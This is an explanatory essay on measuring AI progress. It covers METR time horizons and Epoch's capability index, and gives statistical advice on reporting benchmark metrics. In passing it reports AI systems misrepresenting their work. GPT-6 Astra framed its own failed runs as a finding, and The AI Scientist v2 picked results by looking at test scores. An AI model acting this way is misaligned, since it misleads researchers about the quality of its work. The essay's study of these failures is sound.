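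A model with a 50% time horizon of four hours can consistently succeed on some four-hour tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR's estimates have wide error bars. It put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the note's author had no idea whether the true value was nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because tasks that are unusually hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Even so, the author saw little reason to care whether a new model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

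Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. Measured by the same method, horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen are 40 to 100 times shorter. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, with success criteria that a program can check. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, and someone who already knows the project would often be faster. When METR judged models' work as a whole instead of by automatic tests, performance dropped substantially.

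Human time is a proxy for difficulty, and in some fields it is a bad one. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on tasks about understanding videos. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success. Price should rise with the hours of work involved, and the January note could not explain the result. If longer tasks in a field aren't harder for models, a time horizon for that field has no useful meaning.

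### A handful of long tasks

Much of the criticism concerns the longest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original measure mostly took people eight hours or less. Opus 4.6 was then estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who had recently joined METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. There were far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and more of the long tasks had human completion times that were guesses.

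Changing a few tasks can therefore change the headline number. METR had published the instructions and solutions for about 15% of its tasks. When it excluded those tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40% (almost five hours) to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. Anthropic, the model's developer, said it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on this type of work elsewhere, so the scores were probably real, but five tasks are very few to account for such a large difference.

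Readers on the forum LessWrong had a similar argument about Opus 4.5 in *Bayesians are updating too much on AI capability speed*. One reader suggested that the model's big jump came from a few tasks in the range of two to four hours, perhaps because of training on cybersecurity. Another replied that the charts showed a larger improvement on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. That answers the specific point, but the longer range also has too few tasks.

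Some errors in the human times raise horizon estimates and others lower them. METR estimates that 80% of its expert guesses fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest times in a noisy list are likely to be overestimates, and correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR regards that figure as very uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) counted the failed human attempts that METR leaves out, which raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. That justifies ignoring some failures, but ignoring all of them must make at least some tasks look shorter than they are.

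METR's main reply is that the trend matters more than any single model. In its January note, METR stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months. It accepts that GPT-2's horizon might be 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds, but this sixfold difference changes the doubling time by only about a fifth. Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, came out in November 2025, 81 months after GPT-2 in February 2019. Reaching that horizon takes about 15 doublings from 0.5 seconds, or one every 5.4 months, and 12.5 doublings from 3 seconds, or one every 6.5 months.

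ErnestScribbler's reanalysis supports this reply. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human completion times could change individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possible bias that was impossible to test.

Trends over short periods are much less secure. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models themselves had not changed. METR (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2024 consequently dropped from 109 days to 89, which raises the implied growth in horizons from about tenfold a year to about 17-fold. Claims that progress sped up in 2025 or 2026 rest on similarly short periods, and the newest models in them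 are near the limit of what the tasks can measure.

### Equal steps on the chart

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, so a rise from 3 minutes to 30 looks as large as a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the two rises are equally hard for AI. They used the results of 26 models to estimate each task's difficulty for AI, then compared it with the time the task takes humans. For most task lengths the relationship was close to a straight line, as METR assumes. Between 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a 30-minute task was barely harder for a model than a 2-minute one.

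A model whose horizon rose from 3 minutes to 30 had therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rose from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A curve that allowed for the flat stretch predicted unseen results better than the straight line on all 12 measures, and most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of those models, the new horizon fell outside METR's original 95% interval.

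The leading models passed that stretch long ago, but the finding also matters for longer tasks, because there is no particular reason for the line to stay straight beyond 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are only slightly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, horizons will rise sharply without much change in the models. If they are much harder, horizons will seem to stall.

Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability as a number not tied to human time. After rescaling, this measure matched METR's published chart almost exactly, and more closely than their improved horizons did. METR's estimates may thus be a good measure of ability on these tasks even where the hours attached to them are wrong. All of this assumes that the tasks represent real software work, which Nguyen and Fithian did not test.

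In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. In November it published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), progress on some abilities is still exponential, but models are weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's position is now much narrower than the claims people often use its chart to support. METR sees rapid progress on work that a program can check, but leaves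 open how much of that progress carries over to work that needs judgement.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The time horizon depends on one set of tasks, which models eventually outgrow. Epoch's index combines many benchmarks instead. Ho and colleagues published its statistical model in 2025. It uses the same curve that Desai and colleagues applied to exam-style questions, with whole benchmarks in place of single questions:

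$$\text{score of model } m \text{ on benchmark } b \approx \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch estimates all three together from the published scores, then reports *C* on a convenient scale.

The main attraction is that models don't all need to take the same tests. In this invented example, both benchmarks have an α of 0.1, and test 2 is 20 points harder than test 1:

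| | Capability | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 27% | not tested |
| Middle model | 120 | 73% | 27% |
| New model | 140 | not tested | 73% |

The old and new models have no test in common, but the middle model connects them. It is 20 points above the old model based on test 1 and 20 points below the new one based on test 2, so the new model is 40 points above the old one. A plain average would also rank the old model last, at 27%, and the new one first, at 73%, but it would ignore the tests' difficulty. The capability scale also helps with saturation. Models with capabilities of 140 and 160 would get 95% and 99% on test 1, which looks like a tie, but 73% and 95% on test 2.

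An error in one link of the chain affects every comparison that relies on it. Suppose the middle model's developers had trained it on questions like those in test 1, raising its score on that test from 73% to 88%. The model would now seem to be 30 points above the old one. Test 2 would seem harder as a result, and the new model would seem to be 50 points above the old one, although the old and new models' scores had not changed.

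The formula includes only one kind of capability, so a model with a higher *C* than another should do better on every benchmark in the index, apart from noise. The general factor in benchmark scores makes this a reasonable approximation across a wide range of models, but it is least reliable for models of similar strength, which are the ones people most want to rank.

Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives an example. Epoch also calculates the index separately for certain fields. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored as follows:

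| | First overall score | Overall score on 23 October 2026 | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | **166** | **169** | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 166 | **167** |

Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed by three points in software engineering. One value of *C* can't represent both results. Astra's overall lead therefore depends partly on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains. For a company that wants a programming assistant, the software score is more useful.

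The later overall scores come from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch had re-estimated both models' scores. One rose by three points and the other by two, which widened the gap between them from two points to three. The shared rise is not evidence about the models, because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The change in the gap can matter, but it could be almost zero because the scores are rounded to whole numbers. Still, the revisions are as large as the lead itself, so a two-point difference is weak evidence that one model is more capable than the other. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some models' scores on the cybersecurity version of the index come from only a few tests.

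Larger differences in score are more useful. On the cybersecurity index, the best model with openly available weights scored 160, between GPT-5.4, a closed model from March 2026 that scored 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, which scored 162. Epoch concluded that open models were about six or seven months behind closed ones. No single benchmark would give such a convenient estimate, and an error of a point or two would change it only slightly.

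Other indices have the same problem with results that move in opposite directions. Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, found Astra about 90 Elo points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on long office assignments. Elo ratings are based on pairwise comparisons, and a 90-point lead corresponds to winning about 63% of them. But Astra's score for presentation quality was lower than Sol's.

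### Is progress speeding up?

The most consequential use of Epoch's index so far has been to estimate the speed of progress. In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the interval for this estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Part of the evidence is that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as before.

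The same data points can be interpreted in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's graph with different trend lines. Dprkay thinks that a larger family of models, Mythos, produced a substantial jump, and that progress afterwards was about 1.63 times as fast as before. This is still acceleration, and METR had already argued against a jump alone. But a one-off gain from building a larger model would lead to a different forecast for next year than a lasting doubling of speed. METR also had other evidence, but outsiders can't examine most of it. Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

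Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the unit. Each point on the index represents the same change in the odds of success on a given benchmark. That convention is sensible, but each point may not bring AI equally closer to doing research by itself. The flat stretch in METR's tasks shows how two reasonable units can measure the same progress differently, since a tenfold increase in the time horizon was a small step in difficulty in one part of the range and a large one in another. The index is decent evidence that benchmark performance is improving faster, but much weaker evidence about when AI will be able to take over AI research.

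### Epoch's tests on its own work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to compare these measures with real work. Other people had used the capabilities index to extrapolate time horizons for new models. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap is large enough to discredit the use of extrapolated horizons as forecasts for office work. It doesn't show that METR's measurements are 33 times too high, because the horizons were extrapolated from a different measure and the companies' tasks were messier, and METR itself expects much shorter horizons on messier tasks.

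Epoch made a more direct comparison in October 2026, when it gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got one attempt at each task, about the same background information as a new employee, and no human help. Each task had a rubric listing the requirements that Epoch would expect an employee's work to meet, and the score was the share of those requirements that the model's work met (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely automate the task.

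GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 both averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues warn against reading this as 65% of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier requirements, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of these pieces. In one research task, Astra set such a low limit on the length of the answers it was collecting that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Such a report can still earn rubric points for many of its other parts, even though the mistake invalidates its main conclusion.

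In November, Epoch again tested models on its own work, this time six, including the newer GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the capabilities index.

A test like this could also separate two models that tie on the index. Suppose one model averaged 17 points more than the other on 11 tasks, the number in October, with one attempt at each. How much this would count against the index depends on how consistent the gap is from task to task. If the gap had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or 7.5 points, and the 95% interval would run from almost zero to 34 points. If the standard deviation were only 15 points, the interval would be about 7 to 27. Counting wins is even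 less sensitive, because one model would have to beat the other on at least 10 of the 11 tasks for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Even if the gap were certainly real, it would count against only some uses of the index. It would refute the idea that two models with equal scores are equally good at every job, which the split between mathematics and software had already made hard to believe. It would be weak evidence about whether the index tracks years of progress across dozens of benchmarks. Epoch's tasks also come from a single small research organisation, and a hospital or a law firm might find the two models equally good or rank them the other way round.

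No model reliably met Epoch's standard in either month, a finding that is more convincing than a comparison of two models would be. In the October test, models also did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. METR reached a similar conclusion in November with different tasks and graders. A high position on either measure is therefore poor evidence that a model can do a researcher's whole job.

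Epoch's test has a selection effect that makes models look worse. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and now partly automates that step. Leaving the task out makes sense for finding what models still can't do, but if Epoch keeps removing tasks as models master them, the average could stay near 65% for years while models take over more of the work. An index that links old benchmarks to new ones would show that progress.

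## Reporting several metrics and fitting the claim to them

Epoch published its average score of 65% with a warning against misreading it. Papers that introduce benchmarks often give less guidance on interpreting scores. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 40.7% scored answers by exact match alone. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it measured.

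The review began with 46,114 papers from six major conferences. Bean and colleagues kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models, then used a language model to cut these to 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and discarded 77 more. For 46 papers, a second expert repeated the coding. Average agreement was 0.524, where 0 is no better than random guessing and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean two experts agreed about 76% of the time, so the review's percentages are rough. The 53.4% is probably too high, because it includes authors who only suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

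Reporting a single metric has long been common. In *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence*, Blagec, Dorffner and colleagues (2020) analysed 32,209 results from 3,867 papers, which volunteers and others had entered on the website Papers with Code. The site listed only one metric for 77.2% of the benchmark datasets. Among datasets whose listed metrics included accuracy, 83.1% had no other metric. These figures could overstate the problem, because some papers may have reported metrics that nobody entered on the site.

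In *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice*, Hutchinson, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2022) found that, of 195 papers on language and vision that evaluated a model, 31 tested whether differences were statistically significant and 26 gave error bars or something similar. None of the 73 papers from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, tested significance. Hutchinson and colleagues also describe the series of simplifications by which researchers get from "this model is suitable for use" to "this model is accurate". For example, researchers treat all errors as equally bad and stop looking at the inputs once they have the scores. A vision system that misses a pedestrian on the pavement then gets the same score as one that misses a pedestrian crossing the road.

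### Ten metrics can mislead as easily as one

Reporting more metrics seems the obvious remedy, but it also gives authors more chances to find a flattering result. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and its authors compare the two on ten independent metrics. If each metric has a 5% chance of showing a "significant" gain by luck, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

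(With the usual two-sided test, half of the 5% goes to false losses, and the chance of at least one false gain is 22%.)

Real metrics are rarely independent, because they score the same outputs. If the chance errors in the ten measured leads are correlated, the risk falls:

| Correlation between any two metrics' errors | Chance of at least one false gain in ten |
|---|---|
| 0 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 25% |
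| 0.9 | 12% |
| 1 | 5% |

A drawback of correlated metrics is that a lucky test set tends to raise a method's scores on all of them together. A method can then win on eight of ten metrics because of the same luck, without eight independent pieces of evidence that it is better.

Two metrics are enough to give authors this kind of choice. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a comparison of ways to train a language model by reinforcement learning. A method called COMBO won on validation accuracy at step 40, while another, GSPO, won by about 67% on the highest reward reached within the full 100-step budget. Someone who looked at both results before choosing a metric could have declared either method the winner. Even one metric can leave room for choice. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) reports a comparison on LIT-PCBA, a benchmark for finding molecules that bind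 to proteins, in which the winner depended on whether the authors gave the mean or the median.

Automated research systems can make such choices too, and not always to make their results look better. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two systems a task with two equally suitable metrics, and altered the test labels so that one metric would come out lower. When the instructions listed the metrics in one order, one of the systems, Agent Laboratory, reported only the first metric in all 20 runs, including ten where that metric gave the lower score. With the order reversed, it reported both metrics in 17 of 20 runs, so its selection looks arbitrary rather than dishonest.

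Another system, The AI Scientist v2, did worse at choosing which experiment to report. Luo and colleagues reversed the order of the test scores for five candidate experiments, so that the one with the worst training and validation results had the best test result. The system picked that candidate in 49% of trials, but never when the test scores were in their original order. These systems are from 2025, but any program that can see the test scores while choosing what to report could use them in the same way.

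There are three main defences against selective reporting. The simplest is to name a primary metric before seeing the results. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, advises authors to pick one that fits the main claim and keep it whatever the results. The chance of a false gain on that metric is then 5%, however many other metrics the authors compute. The COMBO comparison shows that they also need to fix the training budget and the point of measurement in advance.

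If several metrics could each support the main claim, authors can correct for the number of tests. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual 5% significance threshold by that number. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a benchmark for AI research assistants, has a task in which a supervisor wants to publish the one significant result out of 12 experiments (p = 0.031) and suppress the rest. The corrected threshold is 0.05/12, or 0.0042, so the result is no longer significant. If the experiments were independent and none had a real effect, there would still be a 31% chance of at least one p-value of 0.031 or lower.

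Bonferroni is stricter than it needs to be. Holm's method gives the same protection by testing the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxing the threshold each time one passes. With p-values of 0.004, 0.020 and 0.030, Bonferroni compares each with 0.0167 and counts only the smallest as significant. Holm compares them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 in turn and counts all three. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict still. It limits the expected share of false findings among those accepted, which suits a paper that screens many effects when a few false findings are tolerable.

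The number of tests also grows with the number of systems, as it did for the gene perturbation methods. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier work showing that testing every pair of systems without correction can produce unstable rankings.

The remaining defence is to report every metric computed, for every system. This doesn't reduce the number of lucky results, but it shows readers how many chances there were to get one. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in language models, takes a similar approach. It reports that it did not correct for multiple comparisons across nine domains and several models and metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026) combines the defences. It divides its tests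 into a primary and a secondary group, applies Holm's method within each, and controls the error rate of the paper as a whole only for the primary group.

### Writing the report

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

- define the phenomenon
- measure only that phenomenon
- choose representative test items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for test questions leaking into training data
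- compare models statistically
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, give related advice to people who run studies. An invented paper on repairing software shows how the advice applies to a comparison of two methods. This is its draft abstract:

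> Our new method for repairing software is better than existing methods. It achieves state-of-the-art results and produces reliable fixes.

The study will compare its method with the strongest existing one on 500 bugs, each from a different open-source Python project. Each method will try every bug five times.

Researchers should first write down a claim that the experiment could refute. Krishnamachari points out that no result can refute "our method is better", because it doesn't specify a measurement or any conditions. A testable version is "our method fixes more Python bugs on the first attempt than the strongest existing method". Following Bean and colleagues, the researchers must also define "fixes". Here a patch counts as a fix if it passes tests hidden from the method. Baltes and colleagues warn that passing tests is only part of code quality, since a patch can pass and still be insecure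 or hard to maintain. The paper should therefore state that its claim is only about passing tests.

The share of bugs fixed on the first attempt is a suitable primary metric when a programmer sees only one suggested patch. Baltes and colleagues require a reason of this kind for choosing a metric. They do not accept its use in earlier papers as sufficient justification, although such precedent guided many organisers of biomedical imaging competitions. A paper also needs to report the metric's exact settings. Liao, Taori and colleagues report in *Are We Learning Yet?* that changing BLEU's settings can move a score by as much as 1.8 points. On one translation dataset, the best two systems were 0.14 points apart.

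**The secondary metrics.** Each of these should be able to reveal a particular way in which the main result could mislead. The authors choose two. The share of bugs fixed on all five attempts would reveal a method that often succeeds by luck. If a method had an independent 70% chance of fixing each bug on each attempt, it would fix 99.8% of them at least once in five attempts but only 17% all five times. The share of first patches that break another feature would reveal harmful side effects. Krishnamachari recommends keeping the set small, including a measure of cost, and reporting all of it even if it is unflattering. The invented paper would be stronger with a cost metric, but these are its results:

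| Metric | Old method | New method | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed on the first attempt (primary) | 52.0% | 58.0% | +6.0 (1.9 to 10.1) |
| Fixed on all five attempts | 38.0% | 33.0% | −5.0 (−8.8 to −1.2) |
| First patch broke another feature | 6.0% | 6.4% | +0.4 (−1.9 to 2.7) |

**The uncertainty.** The intervals are for the differences, not for each method's score, because the claim is about a difference. On the first attempt, only the new method fixed 70 of the bugs, and only the old one fixed 40. The standard error of the lead is

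$$\frac{\sqrt{70 + 40 - (70-40)^2/500}}{500} \approx 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. If the authors had ignored the fact that both methods tried the same bugs, they would have got 3.1 points, and an interval that included zero. Krishnamachari recommends giving the size of the difference first, then the interval and the conditions, and the p-value last. The p-value here is about 0.004, which is evidence of a difference but doesn't tell a programmer whether six points are worth the trouble of switching.

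The last row of the table does not show that the new method is as safe as the old one. That claim would have required deciding in advance how large an increase in broken features could be ignored. With a limit of two points, the claim would fail because the interval extends to 2.7.

A paper that compares many systems should report the rank correlations between its metrics to show how much they disagree. Here there are two methods, so the paper only needs to report that the new one wins on first attempts and loses on consistency. Neither interval includes zero, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the reversal.

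The table shows that the new method is less consistent but not why. To look for a reason, the authors should read the 60 bugs that the old method fixed all five times and the new one didn't, and the 35 for which the opposite is true. Suppose that in 41 of the 60, the new method's failed patches changed several files although the fault was in one. The authors might suspect that the method plans changes that are too large. Bean and colleagues recommend this kind of error analysis, and Baltes and colleagues add that researchers should report how common each type of failure is. Since the authors found the pattern after seeing the results, they should present it as a hypothesis and test it on new bugs. Lipton and Steinhardt's *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* gives several examples of guesses that authors presented as explanations, including one that a later paper called "well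 known".

**The narrowed claim.** The authors can now rewrite the abstract:

> On 500 bugs from open-source Python projects, our method fixed more on the first attempt than the strongest existing method (58% against 52%), but it succeeded on all five attempts for fewer bugs (33% against 38%). We could not determine whether it breaks other features more often.

The new sentence replaces "better" with a result on a named metric. It omits "state-of-the-art", which would hide the loss on consistency, and "reliable", which the results contradict. It is also more useful to readers choosing between the methods. A programmer who reviews every patch might choose the new method, while a company that applies patches automatically might keep the old one.

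A narrower claim needn't be a weaker one. Krishnamachari, for example, starts with the claim that one way of scheduling computer jobs cuts the average delay by 60% compared with another. The rewritten version reports cuts of 63% to 92% across four levels of load, with 30 simulated runs at each, and adds that the advantage shrinks when job sizes follow a less extreme distribution.

### Where the advice differs

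The published guidelines are consistent on most of this but differ on how much is compulsory. Baltes and colleagues say researchers "must" justify each metric and "should" repeat experiments and analyse errors. Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item on their checklist, and suggest publishing the checklist as an appendix with a reason for each item skipped. Baltes and colleagues contrast their approach with guidelines for human–computer interaction research, which give more weight to authors' time and page limits and ask only for a modest technical evaluation.

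Krishnamachari makes a primary metric central to the design, but Bean and colleagues do not include one in their eight recommendations. The difference makes sense, because someone who builds a benchmark has no favoured method to protect. Researchers who use the benchmark to promote a method should follow Krishnamachari and choose a primary metric, because they do have a stake in the result.

Advice on correcting for multiple comparisons varies too, though the choice of correction often matters little. For intervals that must all hold at once, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends the Šidák correction when there are fewer than 100 cases. With ten tests, the Šidák threshold is 0.0051 and the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0050. *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance* (2025) uses a combined Holm-Šidák correction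 by default. It makes no correction when a user tests only the best system against the runner-up, because the user will pick the best system whatever the test shows.

Guidance on metrics can also repeat mistakes. Krishnamachari calls precision–recall curves more honest than AUROC when one class is rare, but McDermott and colleagues showed that this is wrong as a general rule for comparing classifiers.

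### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can check most of this with a few questions:

- What result would have refuted the main claim?
- When did the authors choose the primary metric, and is there a dated plan or log to confirm it?
- Why does this metric suit the claim, apart from its use in earlier papers?
- Does the paper give every metric for every system, with the same settings and budget?
- How many comparisons did the authors make before arriving at the main result?
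- What counts as one independent case? (A million data packets from one simulated network are still one run.)
- Where do the metrics disagree, and did anyone read those cases?
- Which words in the abstract go beyond what the authors tested?

A paper alone may not show whether its metrics were misused. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to find misuse of metrics in 200 automated research projects, half of which had the problem. It was right 49% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is about chance, and 73.5% when it also saw the logs and code. The researchers had planted many of the faults, so natural ones could be easier or harder to find. Still, a paper that omits an unflattering metric can look exactly like one whose authors never computed it, so reviewers have good reason to ask for logs.

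Reviewers also influence what authors disclose. If they reject the software-repair paper because its method scored lower on consistency, the next authors will be tempted to leave that metric out. Lipton and Steinhardt suggest that reviewers ask whether they would have accepted the paper if the authors had done a worse job.

### The cost to authors and readers

The main objection to these standards is that they slow research down. Lipton and Steinhardt take this seriously, citing the breakthrough paper on ImageNet classification, which combined several techniques without testing each one separately. Some later proved unnecessary, but the experiments were so expensive and the results so important that waiting might not have been worthwhile. High standards can also discourage unusual ideas, and in economics they can delay a paper for years. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that their standards often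 require only a few extra days of experiments and more careful writing, and that authors should set them aside if an idea can't be shared otherwise.

Naming a metric in advance takes no extra computation, and scoring saved outputs with another automatic metric usually takes little. Human ratings and repeated training runs can be very expensive. Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more test cases. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) calculates that a Bonferroni correction for 40 pairs of models multiplies the number needed by about 2.11. Among ten pairs whose scores differed by 2 to 5 points, the correction raised the number that the test couldn't separate from four to six. By the same formula, correcting for three metrics would require about a third more cases, assuming the usual 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A single primary metric avoids the need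 for these extra cases, which is a practical argument for naming one.

Another objection is that reporting several metrics leaves readers unsure which method won. This is a fair complaint about a table of twelve metrics with no indication of which one matters, but it is much weaker against a paper with a primary metric, because readers can see which method won on the question the paper set out to answer. In the software-repair example, omitting the consistency result would make the abstract clearer but would mislead the company that applies patches automatically.

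Long checklists may do some harm. Lipton and Steinhardt worry that overworked reviewers already reward formulaic papers over more ambitious ones, and a checklist could make this worse. There is also little direct evidence that the guidelines improve papers. Bean and colleagues developed theirs from their review and five meetings, and Baltes and colleagues from discussions among 22 researchers. Neither group compared papers that followed the advice with papers that didn't. Until someone does, journals have a stronger case for requiring the steps that take little work (a primary metric, a full table of results, an interval for the main difference and an abstract that matches them) than everything on the lists.
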